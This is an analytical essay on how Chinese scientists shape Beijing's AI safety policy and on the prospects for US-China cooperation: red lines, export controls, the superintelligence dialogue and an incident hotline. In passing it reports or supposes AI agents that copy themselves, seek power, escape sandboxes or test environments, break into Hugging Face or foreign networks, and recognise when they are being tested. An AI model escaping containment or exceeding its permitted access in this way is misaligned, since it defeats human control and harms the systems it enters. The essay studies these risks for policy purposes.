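| October 2023 | Scientists at Ditchley proposed red lines | |
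| February 2024 | | TC260 told providers to watch for deception and self-replication |
| March 2024 | Scientists in Beijing drew red lines at self-copying and power-seeking | |
| May 2024 | | TC260's draft standard omitted these long-term risks |
| September 2024 | | Framework 1.0 described AI that copies itself and seeks power |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| September 2026 | | Framework 3.0 described models escaping from test environments |
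| October 2026 | | Draft export controls mentioned self-replication and sandbox escapes |

The official texts of 2024 are the strongest evidence that experts influence policy. TC260 was already writing about AI that copies itself two years before the escapes of 2026, so those incidents cannot explain its concern. Scientists are the most likely to have brought the idea from research into a government document, much as Xue's committee had done with human control in 2021.

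TC260 published its first warning a month before the scientists' red lines statement from Beijing, so the statement cannot be the source of that warning. At most, it helped to bring the subject back after TC260 dropped it in May. The scientists and TC260 could also both have taken the idea from Western researchers or the Bletchley summit. In that case, expert opinion still mattered, but the Chinese scientists who spoke out were not necessarily the experts who changed officials' minds.

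Events explain the 2026 texts better than expert opinion does. When the agent program OpenClaw spread through China early that year, the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February. The computer emergency centre and the state security ministry followed in March, and TC260 drafted a guide to using the program safely. These institutions reacted within about two months, whereas a non-binding paragraph on AI that copies itself came three years after the 2021 article. In version 3.0, TC260 attributes its examples of disobedient models to industry reports.

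Rivalry with the United States also influences Chinese policy. It could explain the state security minister's September essay, which warned about American models, even if no Chinese scientist had warned about superintelligence.

Earlier expert work may still explain why officials could react so quickly, since officials who suddenly need a policy will probably start with what experts have already written. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance had been working on agent safety before OpenClaw became popular, and 13 companies signed its commitments on agents in early February.

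Sometimes experts repeat the leadership's wording. The Politburo's summary called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in April 2025. The CASS scholars used the same formula in their outline almost a year later, in early 2026. MIRI quotes Xi asking for nearly the same things that July, and TC260 repeated them in September. Because the Politburo used the formula first, the scholars were more likely quoting the leadership than influencing Xi.

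Experts also have reason to ask for what officials will accept. In 2023 Yao and Xue backed a call for a third of research and development funding to go to safety. The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris in 2025 encouraged countries to "increase investment" in safety research but gave no figure. It kept the warning about "catastrophic or existential risks". A scholar at Tongji University argued for treating existential risk from AI as a matter of national security, which would bring it under a doctrine that Xi already promotes.

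Experts who want results have good reason to request only what officials will find acceptable, and this may explain the progress they have made. It also makes their influence hard to measure, because officials can grant many such requests without changing course.

According to Geopolitechs, much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policy. The binding rules give this view some support, since they still deal mainly with content. The main exception so far is a set of draft export controls that the commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of which involve AI. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that one category would ban the export of AI with powerful hacking abilities, and that the criteria include the ability to escape sandboxes and to self-replicate.

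The ministries adopted the scientists' terms for a different purpose. The scientists did not want anyone to build or run a system that could copy itself without human approval. As Colville describes it, the draft would ban the export of such a system but apparently let its developer keep using it in China. Companies would need a licence to export other frontier models that had at least two trillion parameters, were trained with a certain amount of computing power or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. These criteria would identify commercially valuable models as well as they would dangerous ones.

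That spring, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji's law school had proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source AI, which was closer to what the scientists wanted. Their proposal set three levels of concern based on what a model can do and how easily it can spread. The October draft also treats models differently according to their abilities, but this idea is too common to show that the ministries had read the proposal.

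Most likely, experts proposed ideas before officials had much use for them, and officials later chose among those ideas in response to incidents and competition with the United States. Experts have had more influence on which dangers officials mention than on what companies must do about them.

TC260's drafting records could test this explanation, because they would show who removed the long-term risks from the standard in May 2024 and who put similar ones into the framework four months later. If scientists asked for the change and officials agreed, that would be direct evidence of influence. The scientists would deserve less credit if an official requested it after reading about American or British policy. The text of Zheng's lecture would also help, especially if it included proposals that later appeared in Xi's speech.

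Without such records, the most informative cases are those in which expert advice and circumstances favor different policies. In a year with no major incident and no similar American rule, officials might adopt a burdensome measure that scientists have long requested, such as testing open-weight models for weapons risks before release. That would be hard to explain without the experts' influence. If officials instead act only after accidents, and only on the danger most recently in the news, events are the better explanation. TC260's list of priorities for 2027 will be a small test of this kind, because Zhou will have chaired the working group for most of a year when it appears.

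## What expert opinion could change in Beijing's willingness to cooperate

China and the United States have agreed several times since 2023 to cooperate on the dangers of AI, but they have published almost nothing about how they would do it. Chinese experts can help most where leaders have already approved an idea and officials need someone to work out the details. They have much less influence over measures that would require sacrifices from China, such as closing its open-weight models or slowing its laboratories.

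### What each government says it agreed

The first joint text was the Bletchley Declaration. China, the United States and 26 other countries adopted it with the European Union at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and mentioned both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. They promised to study the risks together but took on no specific duties.

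Direct talks followed in Geneva on 14 May 2024, chaired by Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese account, in which both sides recognised that AI brought opportunities and risks. China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and firmly objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The White House said American officials had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. According to World Journal, the two sides did not hold this dialogue again before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

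In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, and it is the clearest limit on AI that they have both put in writing. However, it covers only one decision, and neither side can check that the other is observing it.

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the "two leading AI powers" should work together on developing and governing the technology, but *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI* (Gong, 2026) quotes no agenda from the ministry. World Journal reports a more specific aim from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted best practices that would keep the most advanced models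 away from non-state actors.

The two governments agreed to add an incident channel in September, when Xi visited Washington. According to the White House summary quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and would create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry announced the same measures. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his term "super intelligence", but the ministry said only that it respected the American wording. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) ("US and China agree on communication channel for AI incidents") notes that the White House had not explained when the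 channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they and Bessent described the result differently:

- Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).
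- Trump told reporters the next day that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.
- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

Bessent's version would extend the 2024 nuclear statement to war in general. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes that version, so either government could later deny it or interpret "major" however it liked.

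### Whether the dialogue has met, and who leads it

The new dialogue has met once, by the Chinese commerce ministry's count. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a ministry spokesman saying on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States. The White House seems to have counted the same way, since it called the November session the "next" exchange. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* instead describes the November talks as the first. There seems to be no public report of a separate session that month, although the leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen.

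Neither government appears to have named a head of the dialogue. Bessent set it up with He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade with the United States. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* calls Bessent the lead American official on relations with China. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026) ("When will the China-US AI dialogue first meet? Foreign ministry responds") reports that the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the "competent department" without naming it.

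In 2024 the foreign ministry led the Chinese side, and the science ministry, the CAC and the industry ministry sent representatives. Scientists such as Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen have worked with those three bodies for years. The officials named in reports of the September talks mostly deal with trade or finance, so someone would have to bring the scientists in specially. The trade channel also has advantages, because its negotiators had already met eight times and a vice-premier can commit more of the government than a foreign ministry director can.

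### China's own organisation

China also wants a forum with more members and a wider agenda. Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and by 28 September 2026 a foreign reporter had described it as recently founded. The reporter asked Guo whether the new channel with Washington, which was limited to safety warnings between particular parties, was closer to the American approach than to China's. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Guo answered that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel but was also willing to talk to the United States directly.

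The organisation could give a voice to countries that use Chinese and American models but build none of their own. A government whose hospitals run on a Chinese open-weight model has good reason to care how the developer tested it, but is not part of the dialogue between Washington and Beijing. On the dangers of frontier AI, however, China's organisation can only supplement an agreement with Washington, because without the United States it cannot set limits for OpenAI or Anthropic, and Trump has declared that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

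### Which American policy to believe

Trump has changed his position quickly. On 24 September, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted him as wanting to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position. Two days later, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would not open up its AI to China, because it was at least a year ahead (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Eight weeks after that, he announced joint guardrails.

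His cabinet is divided too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish, KJZZ reports. Yet Bessent also runs the AI talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers, under a rule that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had written. The next day, Guo called American export controls "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

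A Chinese scientist who wants Beijing to accept a burdensome limit would struggle to explain away this record. A sceptical official could ask what China would get in return, and whether the next president, or even the same one a month later, would honour the agreement. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that, according to analysts, threats to the improvement in relations include shifting politics in Washington, the chip rule and an unfinished tariff deal.

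### Three readings of Beijing's motives

If Chinese leaders really fear losing control of AI, they should be willing to give something up to prevent it. They would raise the subject themselves, send technical specialists to the talks, admit to failures of Chinese systems and keep talking during trade disputes. Some of this has happened. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for human control of AI three days after the new chip rule, and he had said much the same to a Chinese audience in July. But Beijing is not known to have told Washington about any failure of a Chinese model, and the Geneva talks lapsed for two years.

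Another reading is that Beijing mainly wants recognition as an equal power and relief from technology controls. If so, we would expect it to prefer forums it helped to found, complain about chip controls whenever AI is discussed, and lose interest in cooperation if Washington won't relax them. The Geneva talks and the new organisation fit this reading well, as does People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026), in which Cui Yige accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation".

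The September talks fit it less well. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the Americans proposed the notification mechanism and that export controls were not on the agenda for AI. Beijing accepted the mechanism anyway. It therefore does not require relief from the controls before it will talk, though it may require relief before agreeing to anything more demanding.

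The most cynical reading is that Beijing talks to look responsible, protect the trade truce and learn about American systems, and has no intention of restraining itself. If that is right, we should expect broad statements, missing details and no burden on any Chinese company. All three fit the record so far, but the same is true of the American side. Trump gave no more detail than Xi did, and he said he did not want to share. Sincere governments could have produced the same vague agreements if their officials had not yet done the detailed work.

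The wish for status best explains Beijing's choice of forums. Fear of losing control better explains why TC260 keeps writing about runaway AI in documents meant mainly for Chinese readers. The cynical explanation, that Beijing's cooperation is tactical, remains plausible because nobody has yet asked Beijing to make a major sacrifice. An embarrassing incident would be a good test. If a Chinese company's agents broke into a foreign network and Beijing reported it before Washington found out, tactics would be a poor explanation. If Beijing closed the channel after the next chip rule, the tactical explanation would look much stronger.

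### From expert meetings to official talks

Scientists cannot remove these suspicions, but they can make an agreement easier to write. At a Track 2 meeting, they can try out wording that a diplomat could not suggest without seeming to make an offer. The International Dialogues on AI Safety produced draft red lines this way. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, began discussing AI and national security in 2019, five years before Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement. These discussions may have contributed to the statement, but American diplomats had also been asking China for such a commitment.

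Expert proposals also need someone to bring them to government officials. Chinese participants who advise ministries can do this more easily than their American counterparts, who may lose their access when a new president takes office. But Chinese advisers are less free to press ideas that officials dislike.

### Six forms of cooperation, from easy to hard

Beijing has not said publicly who would decide on each of these measures, so the third column is inferred from what each body does now.

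| Measure | Chinese experts | Who in the state would have to agree | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | In favour | Leaders have agreed; the CAC, the state security ministry and the armed forces would have to share information | Secrecy, and no definition of an incident |
| Exchange of test methods | In favour | The CAC and the industry ministry, with the state security ministry on sensitive tests | Some tests reveal dangerous knowledge |
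| Mutual recognition of evaluations | Zhou Bowen wants to explore it | The CAC, TC260 and the market regulator | Different requirements and little trust in testers |
| Common red lines | Many senior scientists have signed them | Party leaders, the foreign ministry and the armed forces | Vague wording and no inspections |
| Limits on open weights | Divided | Party leaders and the commerce, science and industry ministries | Commercial and diplomatic benefits of open release |
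| Verified slowdown | Mostly opposed, among those who have spoken recently | Xi and the Politburo | The American lead, chip controls and intrusive checks |

If AI agents that a Chinese company was testing got into an American hospital's records, American officials would need to know whether it was an accident or an attack, how to recognise the agents and whether the company had stopped them. A message from Beijing calling it an accident would be weak evidence on its own, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Technical logs would make the claim easier to check. Experts from both countries could decide in advance what counts as an incident, what a report should contain and how quickly it should arrive.

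Experts could not make officials answer a hotline in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two defence ministries already had a hotline. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which may help if an AI failure looks like a military attack.

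Exchanging test methods is nearly as easy, and Bessent has said he expects it. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him on plans to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Scientists have already begun without a treaty, as Shanghai AI Lab uses the British government's testing software. Both countries would benefit from a method for telling whether a model has recognised a test, but sharing a full set of questions about pathogens could help a terrorist, and a developer could use the questions to train a model to pass. Chinese testers are better placed than anyone else in Beijing to judge which material is safe to share. The American testing centre, CAISI, is part of Lutnick's department, so Bessent would need Lutnick's help to carry out the plans.

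Under mutual recognition, a regulator in one country would accept test results from the other. This could save companies money, which gives officials a reason to support it even if they do not expect a catastrophe. But Chinese tests include questions about Taiwan and socialist values that no American tester is likely to certify, so an agreement would have to cover a narrower subject, such as whether a model helps with cyberattacks. The United States has relied mostly on voluntary tests, so a Chinese result may have no American requirement to satisfy. Americans might also distrust results from CAICT because of its ties to the industry ministry.

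Leaders have already accepted one red line, on nuclear weapons, and perhaps another on military operations. Those limits apply to commanders, but the scientists also want to restrict what laboratories build. Even the military limit may achieve less than it seems to, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's choice of target is "involved" but has little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

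A ban on AI that copies itself without permission is probably the most promising of the scientists' own red lines. Neither government gains much from such a system, and Chinese ministries have already used self-replication as a criterion in their draft export controls. A ban on AI that can carry out cyberattacks would be harder to agree on, because both governments have hackers who would want to use it.

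Beijing may restrict open-weight models without any foreign agreement. Hsu writes in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* that the authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting overseas access to some models. If the aim is to protect a commercial advantage, the limits will cover the most valuable models, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. Chinese researchers who want restrictions based on risk could still try to get dangerous abilities added to the criteria.

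A joint limit on open release would be much harder to agree on. Xi has publicly encouraged releasing models openly, and free models win China goodwill in countries that cannot build their own. Officials could reasonably ask why China should give up this advantage while the United States restricts exports of its best chips.

A verified slowdown is the hardest form of cooperation for experts to win from Beijing. Gao Wen and Gong Ke rejected a slowdown in December, and Xue preferred continuous monitoring. Zeng Yi, who signed the 2023 pause letter, is a more likely supporter. Even if many colleagues joined him, they would have to persuade Xi to accept a slowdown that preserves an American lead, which Trump puts at a year or more.

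Inspectors would also need to know where the large clusters of chips are and what they are computing. American export controls make this harder by giving Chinese companies a reason to hide the chips they have and to buy domestic ones that foreigners can't easily count. Washington could offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, which would test how much Beijing wants relief, but the rule of 16 November moved American policy the other way. Bessent also said after Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

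### How Beijing might react to an accident

A serious AI accident in China could change official policy faster than any scientist could. The November 2026 New York Times opinion article predicted that China would panic and clamp down on its own companies. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium expects officials to restrict access and say little, based on China's handling of COVID-19.

The forecast of a clampdown fits how the Party sees its job. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes *shehui guanli*, or "managing society", the idea that society is inherently unstable and that the state must regulate, monitor and sometimes suppress it. A government that thinks this way can turn suddenly against an industry. In July 2021 China banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which quickly ruined much of a large and popular industry.

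China's response to COVID-19 suggests that both forecasts could be right. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. Twenty days later, the authorities locked down the city of 11 million people. The early secrecy probably made the later measures more drastic, because it gave the virus time to spread.

The collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou in July 2011, which killed 40 people, is a closer parallel because the government was proud of the technology. The government slowed its trains and suspended approval of new lines, while censors restricted press coverage. Six years later, trains between Beijing and Shanghai were again running at 350 kilometres an hour. A clampdown on AI could also be temporary.

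Schaefer's argument matters more for foreign governments. A coming clampdown would make an American pause safer only if Americans could see China slowing down. If Beijing secretly halted work at its laboratories, American companies might keep racing rivals that had already stopped. A clampdown might also apply only to public products, as the chatbot delays of 2023 did. Alarm can also lead Beijing to speed up development, as when it pushed companies to match Claude Mythos Preview.

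Beijing would find it harder to hide an AI accident than a virus outbreak in one city. An escaped agent leaves traces on foreign servers, and researchers anywhere can study an open-weight model that misbehaves. But if American investigators found the traces before Beijing had said anything, they might mistake an accident for an attack.

Experts can do the most to prevent concealment before an incident happens. The doctors in Wuhan knew about the illness before the public did but had no safe way to warn people. One expert draft of a Chinese AI law would protect whistleblowers, and Gong has called for mandatory incident reporting. With both in place, an engineer's warning would be more likely to reach the regulator and, through the new hotline, Washington. It could still fail if the company hid the problem from local officials, if those officials hid it from Beijing, or if Beijing hid it from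 everyone else. The hotline would not prevent the first two kinds of concealment.
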